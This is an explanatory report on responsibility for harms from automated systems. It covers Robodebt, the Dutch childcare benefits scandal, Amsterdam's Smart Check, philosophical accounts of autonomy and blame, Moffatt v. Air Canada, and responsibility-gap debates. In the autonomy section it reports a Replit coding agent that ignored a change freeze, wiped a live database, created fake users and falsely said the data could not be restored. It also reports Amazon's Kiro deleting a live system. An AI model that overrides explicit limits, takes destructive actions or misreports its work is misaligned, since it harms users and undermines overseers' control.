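The government agreed in 2020 to refund the money it had collected, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million to settle a class action. The judge who approved the settlement in 2021 called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration", but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the victims' lawyers had never seen. Two victims used them to challenge the settlement, alleging misfeasance in public office. To prove misfeasance, they would have had to show that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to it, and also knew of or disregarded the likely harm.

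The government settled again, and in June 2026 Beach approved up to A$475 million in further compensation, plus legal and administrative costs. People who had repaid an unlawful debt can take A$1,750 without proving loss, or claim more by documenting what happened to them. Compensation for a psychiatric illness is capped at A$50,000. People who became ill after the death of someone close to them can also claim if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death.

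About 125,000 people registered, and the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The budget measure that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion. Because the case settled, no court has ruled on whether any official committed misfeasance. Beach thought misfeasance would have been hard to prove against individuals, at least for 2015, but that making the government liable for its officials' conduct would have been "smooth sailing". Taxpayers funded the victims' compensation, and the officials paid none of it.

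### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked afterwards whether parents were entitled to it. From 2013 it scored applications for risk using a model that learned from past cases. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the highest-scoring applications went to an official, who received no explanation of the score. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data.

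The model affected whom officials checked, but a rule for recovering benefits caused much of the financial damage. Suppose a family's childcare costs €15,000 a year. The benefit covers €13,000 and the parents must pay the other €2,000, but they can document only €1,700 of their share. Reclaiming a few hundred euros would be proportionate. The tax authority held that parents who had not paid their full share were entitled to nothing, so it would have reclaimed all €13,000. It also refused an ordinary payment plan to parents it decided had acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

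Many of the best-known victims came to the authority's attention through a fraud team's investigations of childminding agencies, not through the model. The team treated parents who used these agencies as suspects, and often stopped their payments before establishing that any of them had done anything wrong. Nationality also played a part in some of these investigations. Much of the scandal would therefore have happened without the algorithm.

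As in Australia, people inside the government had objected. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote a memo saying the authority had treated parents at one agency wrongly and should compensate them. Managers didn't follow the advice. The National Ombudsman publicly recommended compensation for the same group that August, but most of them waited years for it.

In December 2020, the Dutch parliamentary inquiry report *Unprecedented Injustice* blamed the tax authority, ministers, the parliament that had passed the law, and the administrative courts that had upheld the recovery rule. Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021. The same month, prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, partly because it was immune as part of the state. A year later Rutte was prime minister again, leading a coalition of the same four parties. Dennis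 Thompson's objection to collective responsibility applies here, because the public learns little about what each minister did when a whole cabinet resigns. Voters had no clear way to distinguish ministers who had ignored warnings from those who had only served alongside them.

The government promised each affected parent at least €30,000. By 2025 it had recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims, but many claims for further losses remained unresolved. Assessing those losses has been slow because officials must work out what each family would have had without the debt, including any home or job it lost.

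### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer system with Smart Check, a model meant to identify welfare applications that needed further investigation while reducing the number of people investigated for no good reason. *MIT Technology Review*, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reported on the project in June 2025, with access to the city's model and data.

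The city left out nationality and gender, and chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect. It consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, which opposed the project. When engineers tested the model on past cases, it wrongly flagged people of non-Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. They changed how much weight each case had in the training data, and the difference shrank.

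In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on real applications. The bias reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was not clearly better at finding applications with problems. The city ended the project.

The pilot was small, so chance may explain some of the differences between groups. Ending it also meant that caseworkers, who may have biases of their own, went back to choosing whom to investigate. But the city had defined success before it started, measured the results and had an elected official who could stop the project. Australia, by contrast, expanded Robodebt in 2016 without properly evaluating its pilot.

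### Simple rules and learned models

Robodebt shows that an automated system can leave people with no one to question even without an opaque model. The division by 26 was simple arithmetic, but the woman in the example couldn't check it because her debt notice didn't show it and no officer had looked at her file. The government caused this problem by the way it wrote its letters and staffed its phones, and could have fixed it without changing the code.

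After a successful challenge, a simple rule is easier to correct than a learned model. Every averaged debt had the same flaw, so once the government conceded that averaging alone could not prove a debt, it could identify the affected debts and cancel them together. Amsterdam's engineers could see how their model worked but could not predict whom it would wrongly flag on new applications. Parents wrongly selected by the Dutch model had no comparable rule to challenge, and could discover a pattern only if someone compared error rates across many families.

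### Gaps in responsibility, or powers nobody used?

Most of what went wrong in Australia was an accountability gap. Department heads could have asked for independent legal advice in 2015, and officials could have told the Ombudsman the truth in 2017. The anti-corruption agency could have investigated in 2023, but it did so only after complaints forced it to reconsider. The failure to prosecute Withnell and Wilson is different, because the limits on using compelled testimony protect everyone who is made to testify.

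The best candidates for a responsibility gap in Robodebt are the officials who honestly believed it was lawful. Before 2015, compliance officers had sometimes averaged income when they looked for better evidence and couldn't find it. Two of the officials who developed the scheme thought that doing this automatically was no different in principle, and both inquiries believed them. But the National Anti-Corruption Commission also found that their branch was profoundly ignorant of social security law and had failed to involve the department's lawyers properly. By Thompson's standard that ignorance was negligent, so it reduces their blame without removing it. It does not excuse the more senior people who should have insisted on a legal opinion.

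Dutch officials had a seemingly stronger excuse, because the country's highest administrative court agreed with them that the law required them to reclaim the full benefit. In October 2019 the court reversed its position and ruled that the authority could reclaim a proportionate amount. Parliament had not amended the relevant law in the meantime, so officials and judges probably had more discretion all along than they believed or admitted. An official in a local office could reasonably defer to the court, but the people running the tax authority could have asked ministers to change the law once they saw families losing a year's benefit over a few hundred euros.

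Amsterdam's pilot comes closest to a responsibility gap, although it did far less harm. The model's designers may have been careful and tested for bias, yet had no way of knowing that it would wrongly flag a particular application. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is to blame in such a case. But the city chose to run the pilot knowing that some flags would be wrong, so it owed the wrongly flagged applicants an explanation and a quick way to clear their names.

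## Does a system that acts alone have the autonomy that blame requires?

Amsterdam's welfare model wrongly flagged people despite its designers' efforts, but few people would blame the model itself. Blaming software seems less strange when it plans its own work, changes course after a failure and explains its choices in fluent English. Whether such a system could deserve blame depends on what kind of autonomy it has.

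### Two meanings of "autonomous"

Functional autonomy is the ability to run unattended, which a washing machine has a little of and a driverless taxi has a lot of. Strong autonomy is the ability to set, reflect on and revise one's own ends and principles. The idea comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that an autonomous being obeys only moral laws that it gives itself. A taxi driver exercises strong autonomy when she turns down a profitable fare to take an injured stranger to hospital because she thinks it would be wrong to drive past. A driverless taxi might make the same journey, but only because somebody booked it.

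Authors use different labels for these two senses of autonomy. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes weak autonomy, in which a system chooses its own means to goals that others give it, from strong autonomy, in which it can also define its goals and change the standards by which it judges them. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019) contrast a descriptive use of "autonomy" for technology with a normative use for people. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022), the philosopher Erich Riesen distinguishes functional from moral autonomy.

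Tollon's *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines* repeats an example from the philosopher Deborah Johnson and her co-authors. A traffic light and a traffic officer do the same job at a junction, but they are not morally alike. We can ask an officer who waves a lorry into a cyclist's path what she was thinking, whereas if a light does the same, we ask who maintains it.

Tollon doubts that engineers should call their systems autonomous even in the functional sense, because developers repeatedly run a system, find errors and repair it, which makes its performance partly theirs. This standard seems too strict, since a taxi that engineers updated last night still drives today with nobody steering. But the developers' part in its performance is a good reason to ask who made the last update.

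### Boden's three dimensions

In *Autonomy*, Wheeler treats autonomy as a matter of degree, starting from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's proposal that an agent is more autonomous the more it controls its own behaviour. An agent can control its behaviour without controlling everything that affects it. Wheeler's example is a footballer who can't control the wind but allows for it when taking a free kick.

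Boden asks how far an agent's own experience has shaped it. If two robots leave the factory identical and later react differently to the same obstacle because their experiences have differed, they have gained some individuality.

She also asks how far the agent generates its own behaviour, rather than following an outside design. Her model is self-organisation, in which simple parts that follow local rules produce an orderly whole. In a simulation by Craig Reynolds, each simulated bird stays near its neighbours, avoids crowding them and matches their speed. The birds form a flock that holds together around obstacles, although they follow no rule about flocks. Slime moulds also organise themselves, so self-organisation alone is not enough for autonomy.

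The remaining dimension is reflection, the ability to examine and change the mechanisms that drive one's behaviour. For example, a teacher might notice that she marks harshly when tired and stop marking at night.

Wheeler thinks an agent could score well on all three and still fall short of full autonomy, which also requires a life-plan that the agent arrives at itself and can revise as it learns. A nurse has such a plan if she retrains as a carpenter because her view of what matters has changed. Wheeler makes the requirement less daunting by asking whether a machine could revise the values, desires and beliefs that guide its choices. Some neuroscientists think the brain does this by Bayesian inference, which adjusts confidence in a belief according to how well it fits new evidence. AI systems have used the same method for decades.

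That only weakly supports the possibility of building strong autonomy. A spam filter can use Bayesian inference too, but it revises only its estimate of which emails are junk. Wheeler also leaves open what makes a value the machine's own and whether the machine must be conscious.

### Where four systems stand

Boden proposed no unit of measurement, so these placements are rough judgements.

| System | Shaped by its own experience | Generates its own behaviour | Reflects on and changes itself | Has a life-plan it can revise |
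|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No |
| CV ranker | By training data; usually fixed while in use | Partly: it learned scoring patterns that nobody wrote | No | No |
| Driverless taxi | By data from the whole fleet | Partly: it plans each manoeuvre | No | No |
| Language-model agent | By training, and often by notes it keeps | Largely: it writes its own plans and intermediate goals | It criticises and rewrites its plans; how deep this goes is disputed | Not in ordinary use; some would count preferences from training as a start |

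The taxi has much more functional autonomy than the CV ranker, but barely more of the autonomy that blame requires. It can choose when to change lanes, but it can't assess whether it should be carrying passengers at all. It also has little individuality, because it shares its software with the rest of the fleet.

Language-model agents are harder to classify. In 2026 they write and run code, operate other software, divide work among copies of themselves and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. When a test fails, an agent can write out what was wrong with its plan and try another. Wheeler, writing before these agents existed, thought the best models of reflection were probably older AI programs built from explicit, language-like rules. Current agents reason in language, though nobody wrote the rules for that reasoning.

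Anyone with the logs can check much of what an autonomous system does, but people dispute how to explain it. In 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, told a coding agent made by the company Replit not to touch live data. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, report that the agent wiped a database with records of more than 1,200 executives, created over 4,000 fictitious users and said that the lost data could not be restored. Lemkin then restored it. Medsker and Virmani say that the agent lied. But a lie requires an intention to deceive, and the false statement alone doesn't show whether the agent had one or produced a plausible answer without checking.

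Agents can also surprise their users without having ends of their own. Medsker and Virmani report that in December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a defect in a billing tool but instead deleted the live system and rebuilt it, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Nobody wanted that method, but the agent used it to reach a goal that a person had set. Popa argues in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that any goals artificial systems set are sub-goals that serve the purposes people designed the systems for. An agent that dropped its assignment because it had come to value something else, and kept to that decision in later work, would be better evidence of strong autonomy, though its developer would still have to rule out a malfunction.

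### Can people keep control of a more autonomous machine?

Giving a machine more control does not always leave people with less. Without a thermostat, a householder has to keep deciding whether to switch the boiler on, and the house is often too hot or too cold. With one, she gets the temperature she wanted. By giving up minute-to-minute control of the boiler, she gains more control over the temperature, which is what she cares about.

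Automation doesn't lie on a single scale either. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates the type of automation from its level. The type is the work the machine does, which can be gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action or carrying the action out. The level is how the person and the machine divide control, as Taylor (2013) defines it in *What to Automate*. One hiring platform could score every CV automatically but leave each rejection to a recruiter. Another could have a recruiter score every CV and then automatically reject everyone below 70. Neither platform is simply more autonomous than the other.

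For any one kind of work, a higher level does mean that the machine controls more of it. But people can control the machine beforehand by deciding what it may do and where. Riesen's example is Harpy, an Israeli weapon that can find and attack a target without any link to an operator, but attacks only military radars within a limited area. Riesen says that such weapons extend human agency, because they inherit their goals from people and carry out judgements that people made earlier. On this view, they can malfunction but can't commit war crimes. Schraagen (2024) similarly describes military systems as having only "bounded autonomy", and argues that this makes meaningful human control over them possible.

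People can control a machine in advance only if it reliably carries out their earlier decision and they foresaw the circumstances in which it would act. Riesen treats reliability as a matter for testing. Foresight matters because, for example, an instruction to attack radars gives a bad result if the enemy puts one on a hospital roof.

A language-model agent may not follow even a clear instruction. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent made changes anyway. Medsker and Virmani point out that removing its permission to write to the live database would have stopped it. A deployer who relies only on a written instruction therefore has less control than one who also limits the agent's permissions, even if their agents are equally capable.

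### Is it a mistake to call machines autonomous?

Medsker and Virmani argue that confusing the engineer's meaning of autonomy with Kant's is a category mistake, like asking whether one number is heavier than another. The University of Cape Town's *Self-Driving Cars & Care Bots* (2025) recommends calling machines "independent" rather than "autonomous". It argues that autonomy requires self-legislation, moral responsibility and free will, and that machines lack all three because programming and outside inputs determine what they do.

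The argument's weak point is its appeal to what determines a machine's behaviour. Genes, upbringing and circumstances may also determine what people do, and many philosophers think people could still be free and responsible. For this reason, Tollon objects to resting the case on a contested theory of free will. The argument is stronger if it relies only on self-legislation, because nobody has shown that a current system chooses the principles it acts on.

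If so, machines happen to lack strong autonomy, and the comparison with numbers is overstated. The Cape Town article accepts that a conscious machine able to revise its own ethics would reopen the debate, whereas no discovery could make one number heavier than another.

The charge of a category mistake is more convincing against the inference from "nobody was supervising the software" to "the software is responsible". Medsker and Virmani worry that calling a failure "autonomous behaviour" ends the inquiry before anyone asks who gave the software its permissions. After the Kiro outage, however, Amazon blamed user error, saying an engineer's permissions were too broad. Medsker and Virmani consider this unfair to an engineer who had no chance to interrupt the agent, but permissions are the kind of human decision they want people to examine. Their better complaint is that Amazon required two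 people to approve changes but had never extended that rule to agents' actions. Whoever was in charge of the rule should answer questions too.

### Moral agency without a mind

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in 2004 that a machine can be a moral agent without consciousness or free will. They define agency at a chosen "level of abstraction", which is a set of features to observe. At their level, an agent is anything that interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without a direct outside cause, and can adapt its behaviour through experience. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. A thermostat doesn't meet the adaptability condition because it can't change its own rule. A CV ranker that learns from recruiters' clicks would probably qualify.

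Floridi and Sanders want people to be able to identify the ranker as a source of harm, and to correct, disconnect or delete it, without first settling whether it has a mind. In this report's terms, they assign the ranker causal responsibility, but they do not think it deserves blame.

Critics, including Johnson, object that this level of abstraction leaves out the people who designed the system. If we observe only the inputs, outputs and learning of the haulage firm's ranker, it appears to act alone and we miss the manager's cut-off of 70. Popa gives the example of a mental health app that overestimates the risk of self-harm when it is unsure. A full explanation has to include its designers' goal of encouraging people to seek help as well as its code, and the designers are among the people to question if the app fails. Floridi and Sanders could reply that investigators are free to examine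 the designers separately. They are, but an organisation that wants to avoid an investigation has a reason to choose a description that omits the designers.

Functionalists accept that people designed the system but still give the machine a kind of responsibility. Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein (2024), in *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating responsibility as a social role meant to encourage good behaviour. They make the machine responsible for carrying out its task ethically, while people remain responsible for designing, supervising and updating it, and ultimately for the whole socio-technical system. They describe a trading program that would maximise profit within ethical limits on where money comes from and goes, and check each decision against ethical rules before acting.

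This is role responsibility, which is harmless as long as nobody mistakes it for blame. Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues say that the responsibility given to AI can't focus on blame. If the program fails, its owners can retrain it, but retraining doesn't explain the failure to the victims or compensate them.

Others think that machines may already have some of the autonomy that blame requires. *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024) places autonomy on a continuum and argues that language models have some, because their outputs reflect goals or values encoded in their training data. Popa would reply that these are human goals. But people also get their first values from parents and teachers, so the outside origin of a model's values can't settle whether it is autonomous. It matters more whether an agent can examine its values, reject some of them and act on that judgment. A language model can criticize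 its own instructions, but the developer usually decides whether the next version changes.

Even if strong autonomy comes in degrees, a small degree of it might not be enough for blame. Parents hold a ten-year-old partly responsible for breaking a window but don't hold a toddler responsible at all, although the toddler has some ability to choose. A machine with a small degree of strong autonomy could likewise deserve a little blame or none.

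### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly said that customers could apply for the reduction after buying a ticket, and the airline then refused to pay it. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal said the airline was in effect claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

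The tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and awarded Moffatt C$812. As Medsker and Virmani explain, the tribunal held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it appears on an ordinary page or comes from a chatbot. Air Canada had provided the chatbot for customers to use, and had not shown why they should check its answers against another part of the site.

The tribunal did not need to decide whether the chatbot had any kind of autonomy. If an employee in the airline's call centre had given the same wrong answer, the airline would normally still have owed the customer, even though the employee has strong autonomy and might deserve some blame for not checking. So Air Canada's argument would probably have failed even if the chatbot had been a full moral agent.

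The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Medsker and Virmani note that the facts were unusually simple, with one victim, one false statement and one company. If an agent makes a mistake while booking a trip through several companies' systems, the companies could argue for much longer about whose agent it was.

### What strong autonomy would change

A machine without strong autonomy can't deserve blame, however much harm it causes. Deleting or retraining it may prevent further harm, but it isn't deserved punishment. The people involved deserve as much blame as their knowledge and control justify, and a vendor doesn't reduce its share by calling the product autonomous. When a self-driving car crashes, Wheeler suggests looking at the company that owns the car, the car's designers and any safety driver, but doubts that we could use one rule to choose among them in every case.

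Riesen is more confident that responsibility will shift to the right people. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians, responsibility may fall on the commander who launched it, the company that tested it badly or the body that set too lax a safety standard. Riesen welcomes this shift partly because guilt, like pain, may do disproportionate damage when one person bears all of it. If the damage rose with the square of each person's share, ten people with one unit of guilt each would together suffer a tenth as much as one person with ten units. That might be better for soldiers, but it is less obviously better for the victims' families, who could face ten people who each admit to very little.

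Riesen also concludes that there is no responsibility gap, but this doesn't follow from the machine's lack of strong autonomy. A landslide lacks it too, and sometimes nobody is to blame for one. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines can cause harm that nobody could have predicted or controlled.

If a machine did have strong autonomy, it could deserve some of the blame. This would not excuse a careless vendor, just as a firm that hires a dishonest accountant without checking references is still at fault. But another agent's informed and deliberate choice can reduce the blame on people who acted earlier. Suppose a vendor had tested its agent thoroughly, and the agent knowingly broke a clear rule for reasons of its own. The vendor would then be less to blame, like a careful employer whose employee steals from a customer, though it might still be liable.

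Companies would therefore have a motive to claim strong autonomy for their products, and victims would need better evidence than the product's own explanation of why it acted. But a being with ends of its own may also have interests, so a company that said its agent deserved blame would find it harder to justify owning, copying and deleting that agent. The agent couldn't pay damages unless the law allowed it to hold money, so an injured person would probably still have to sue the company.

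## Can there be harm for which no one is responsible?

Suppose a company tests its software carefully and sells it to a careful customer, but the software injures someone in a way that neither expected. If the software can't deserve blame either, nobody seems to. Philosophers have argued since 2004 about whether this really happens and whether it would matter.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias explains in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that responsibility for a machine ordinarily depends on its operating manual. If the machine behaves as the manual describes, the operator could have predicted the results and is responsible for them. If it doesn't, the manufacturer is responsible. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down a house by using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

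Nobody can write a complete manual for a machine that keeps learning while people use it. Matthias's example is a group of lifts in an office tower that learns by trial and error where to send empty cars. If the 34th floor hosts a conference for a week, the system learns to leave cars waiting there, then has to learn a different pattern afterwards. It can test a new pattern only by trying it, so mistakes are part of how it learns. Suppose it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. Matthias thinks it would be unfair to blame the manufacturer, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. In a more serious example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power, then runs into a child.

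The argument has four steps:

1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. Neither the makers nor the operators of learning machines have that control and foresight for some of the outcomes.
3. The machine can't deserve blame.
4. Some harms therefore leave no one to blame.

Matthias concentrated on step 2 and more or less assumed step 3. A programmer who writes every line of a program can find the line that caused an error. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers that nobody can read directly, so its designer can only test it and observe what it does. If it keeps learning afterward, the test results go out of date.

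Step 2 is weaker for the many current systems whose makers stop training them before release. The haulage firm's CV ranker doesn't change between releases, so the vendor can test the version its customers use. Testing can't cover every possible CV, so the ranker may still surprise the vendor, but the vendor will find it harder to claim that nobody could have known.

### Sparrow's war crime

A harm for which no one is responsible leaves a responsibility gap only if someone ought to be to blame. Matthias accepts that if a technician is steering a Mars rover from Earth and it falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. He says little about why anyone ought to be to blame in other cases, but *Killer robots* (Sparrow, 2007) gives a reason that applies to war.

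Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. It does this because it has calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, not because it has malfunctioned or misidentified them. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, but Sparrow finds nobody to try for the aircraft's attack.

The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. In any case, they built it to make choices they couldn't predict, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander accepted a risk, as commanders do when they fire artillery that may land off target. But the more the aircraft chooses its own targets, the less control the commander has over whom it kills. Sparrow rules out holding the aircraft itself responsible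 because punishing it would require it to suffer in a way that people took seriously. If it could suffer like that, sending it to be destroyed would be as bad as sending a soldier to die.

Sparrow then argues that it is wrong to fight with a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible for the deaths it causes. Killing people this way treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why the deaths happened. An army could blame the commander anyway, but it might then punish someone for the machine's decision.

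This premise is plausible for killing but much less so for hiring. An employer with one vacancy has to turn down nearly every applicant, and usually wrongs none of them. Sparrow also combines the demand for someone to blame with the demand for reasons. Someone might be able to give the relatives of the dead reasons even if nobody deserved blame.

### Four gaps and a desire for punishment

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias identified only one of four gaps. They call it the culpability gap, and their example is an avoidable crash of an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented.

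A moral accountability gap exists when people can't explain their own decisions to those affected. A doctor who relies on diagnostic software may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. The haulage firm's recruiter would have the same difficulty explaining a score of 64.

In a public accountability gap, a public body can't explain its decisions to citizens or parliament. When a government replaces caseworkers with software, much of their discretion passes to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies whose work the public never sees. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite American states where contractors could not or would not explain why their systems had made mistakes about welfare benefits.

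The active responsibility gap concerns what people do before anything goes wrong. They may not recognise a duty to prevent harm, or may lack the training or the will to carry it out. For example, an engineer at the hiring vendor might measure only how well the ranker predicts managers' past choices, because they believe that preventing discrimination is the customer's responsibility.

Only the culpability gap is a responsibility gap in the sense used here. The other three are failures to explain or to take care, and organisations can usually correct them. They can also arise without a machine that learns, as all three did under Robodebt, which used simple division.

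People who have been hurt often want someone punished, even if nobody deserves it. In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher called this mismatch a "retribution gap". The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses a closely related objection to military robots, that their use could leave no appropriate person to punish. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, citing Danaher, warn that people will look for a scapegoat. An operator in a moral crumple zone is an obvious candidate. The desire to punish doesn't show that anyone deserves blame, but it is a good reason to tell victims promptly what happened.

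### Choosing to use an unpredictable machine

Even if nobody controls what a learning machine does at the moment of an accident, somebody chose to use it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) compares this to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car during the seizure, but she is still responsible because she knew she might have one and decided to drive.

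Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, make a similar point about child soldiers, whom Sparrow had compared to autonomous weapons. Sparrow thought that a child has too little autonomy to be blamed, but enough that the commander doesn't control what the child does. Simpson and Müller reply that a commander who arms children is plainly responsible for the people they kill, just as it is negligent to let a learner drive alone. They do think a gap can exist in other cases, such as when two ten-year-old boys in England murdered a toddler in 1993. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen the murder, nobody was fully responsible for it. But those parents, unlike the commander, had not armed the children and sent them to fight.

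These comparisons work because the people in them took unreasonable risks. Suppose the driver had gone ten years without a seizure, and her doctor and the licensing authority had cleared her to drive. She still chose to drive knowing there was some risk, but few people would blame her for the crash. The objection therefore shows that someone is to blame when they were reckless or careless in putting a machine to use, but not when the decision was sensible and turned out badly.

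### Foreseeing a kind of harm

In a footnote, Matthias dismissed the idea that makers could foresee errors statistically, arguing that knowing 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly does not guarantee that a particular lift will.

By Thompson's standard for ignorance, people can be responsible for a mistake they did not foresee if a competent person would have expected mistakes of that kind. If a hiring screen wrongly rejects 2% of qualified applicants and 10,000 qualified people apply, the employer can expect to wrongly reject about 200 of them, even though it cannot tell which ones. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that anyone who uses a self-driving car or an autonomous weapon can foresee the kinds of accident it might have, and has a duty to find out about them.

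Defenders of the gap can reply that this makes foresight too easy. "The software might hurt somebody" is true of almost any software and gives its makers no idea what to test. Foreseeing a kind of harm supports blame only if the description is specific enough to suggest a precaution, as it was with the risk that Uber's software would mishandle jaywalkers.

The chapter concedes that a gap in responsibility may remain if nobody could have foreseen the consequences. Such cases should become rarer for any given technology, because later developers and buyers can learn what to look for from each published failure.

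### Accidents without culprits

Simpson and Müller accept that robots could kill people without anyone being to blame, but deny that this is unusual or necessarily wrong. Their example is a bridge that collapses after rain so heavy that engineers expect it only once in 300 years. If a stronger bridge would have taken money from better uses, nobody did wrong by not building one.

A system's "tolerance level" is the reliability it ought to achieve. For some products, we can't tell from a single failure whether they meet it. If it is acceptable for a malaria drug to cause hallucinations in one patient in 1,000, we can't judge the drug from one patient who hallucinates. The manufacturer may owe that patient compensation, since it sold a product that it knew could do this, but it isn't to blame if the drug was worth selling.

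Simpson and Müller set the tolerance level by comparing policies for protecting 20 million people, not just by counting deaths. They borrow part of this comparison from the philosopher James Lenman.

| Policy | Risk of death for each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
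| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as they would be if the government did nothing. Simpson and Müller therefore reject it. They accept G, which makes everyone safer but some people more than others, provided that no available policy would save as many people and share the risk evenly. By the same reasoning, they would allow autonomous weapons that put civilians at less risk than human soldiers do, as long as the makers have reduced the remaining risk as far as technology allows.

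The comparison is also useful outside war. A hiring screen that makes fewer mistakes overall than recruiters do, but more mistakes about older applicants, resembles policy F. The employer can't justify the screen to those applicants by citing its lower overall error rate.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but object that Simpson and Müller assume what they need to show. Engineers broadly agree on what counts as reasonable care in building a bridge, while people are still arguing about what it requires for AI. If reasonable care means doing whatever is technologically feasible, engineers will in effect judge themselves. Courts once relied heavily on doctors' opinions to decide whether another doctor had been negligent, but moved away from this partly because those opinions could favour the profession. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's objection is a good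 reason for someone other than the vendor to set the tolerance level, but harm can still occur without a culprit when everyone has met a fair standard.

### Volunteering to be responsible

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every action in a war. They suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept this responsibility in advance, which they call "blank check" responsibility. For example, a general might accept responsibility for everything a fleet of autonomous aircraft does.

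The general's signature would not change what the general knew or controlled. Someone who promises to pay for a neighbour's broken window owes the money, but isn't to blame for breaking it. An army or a company could pay a person to take the blame, which might satisfy the public without making anyone more careful. Volunteering can create a useful duty to answer questions and pay compensation, but it can't create the blame that Sparrow wanted. Britain's law on automated vehicles relies on such a duty when it requires a company to take responsibility for each car's driving.

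### Too many people to question

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that AI leaves us with too many responsible people rather than too few. Kiener uses "responsibility" to mean answerability, and thinks that a person is answerable for a harm if they helped cause it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong.

Kiener's main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver still owes the child's parents an account, even if he can say only that he did his best and could not have stopped in time. If he said the accident had nothing to do with him, he would wrong them a second time.

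Many people are in the lorry driver's position when an automated car crashes. In one of Kiener's cases, Carol designs software that speeds the car up when the road looks clear, and it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well. The car skids and crashes, though neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole crash. The same goes for testers, regulators and interface designers, if they contributed to it and had a duty to prevent such crashes. A small contribution can weaken the duty to answer but doesn't remove it.

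Kiener admits that this creates a dilemma. A victim can't realistically question everyone, and it seems arbitrary and unfair to question only a few. Volunteers help, because by coming forward they give others permission to question them. It also seems fair to begin with whoever contributed most. Kiener's conditions exclude some people as well, perhaps including the data supplier in the haulage case, which may have had no duty to guard against unfair hiring.

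The obvious objection is that an answer is not the same as blame, so the culpability gap remains. Kiener replies by asking what blame would add once victims could get proper answers. If the answers show that someone was at fault, that person can still be blamed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest that blame also gives people a reason to be careful and expresses that a wrong was done. But blame can't lead people to take better precautions if they have already taken every reasonable one, and they have done no wrong to condemn. Kiener's reply therefore seems right for most accidents. It is less convincing in Sparrow's case, because the surrendering soldiers' deaths look like a crime rather than an accident.

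### Is "responsibility" the wrong word?

Some philosophers think the debate results from using the word "responsibility" for several different things. Instead of asking who is responsible for what Sparrow's aircraft did, we could ask whether the commander had a duty to prevent it, whether she deserves blame for using the aircraft, whether the manufacturer should have warned her, and whether the relatives can claim compensation. On this view, each of these questions has an answer, and a gap appears only if we treat the aircraft as a kind of agent for whose actions some human must be responsible.

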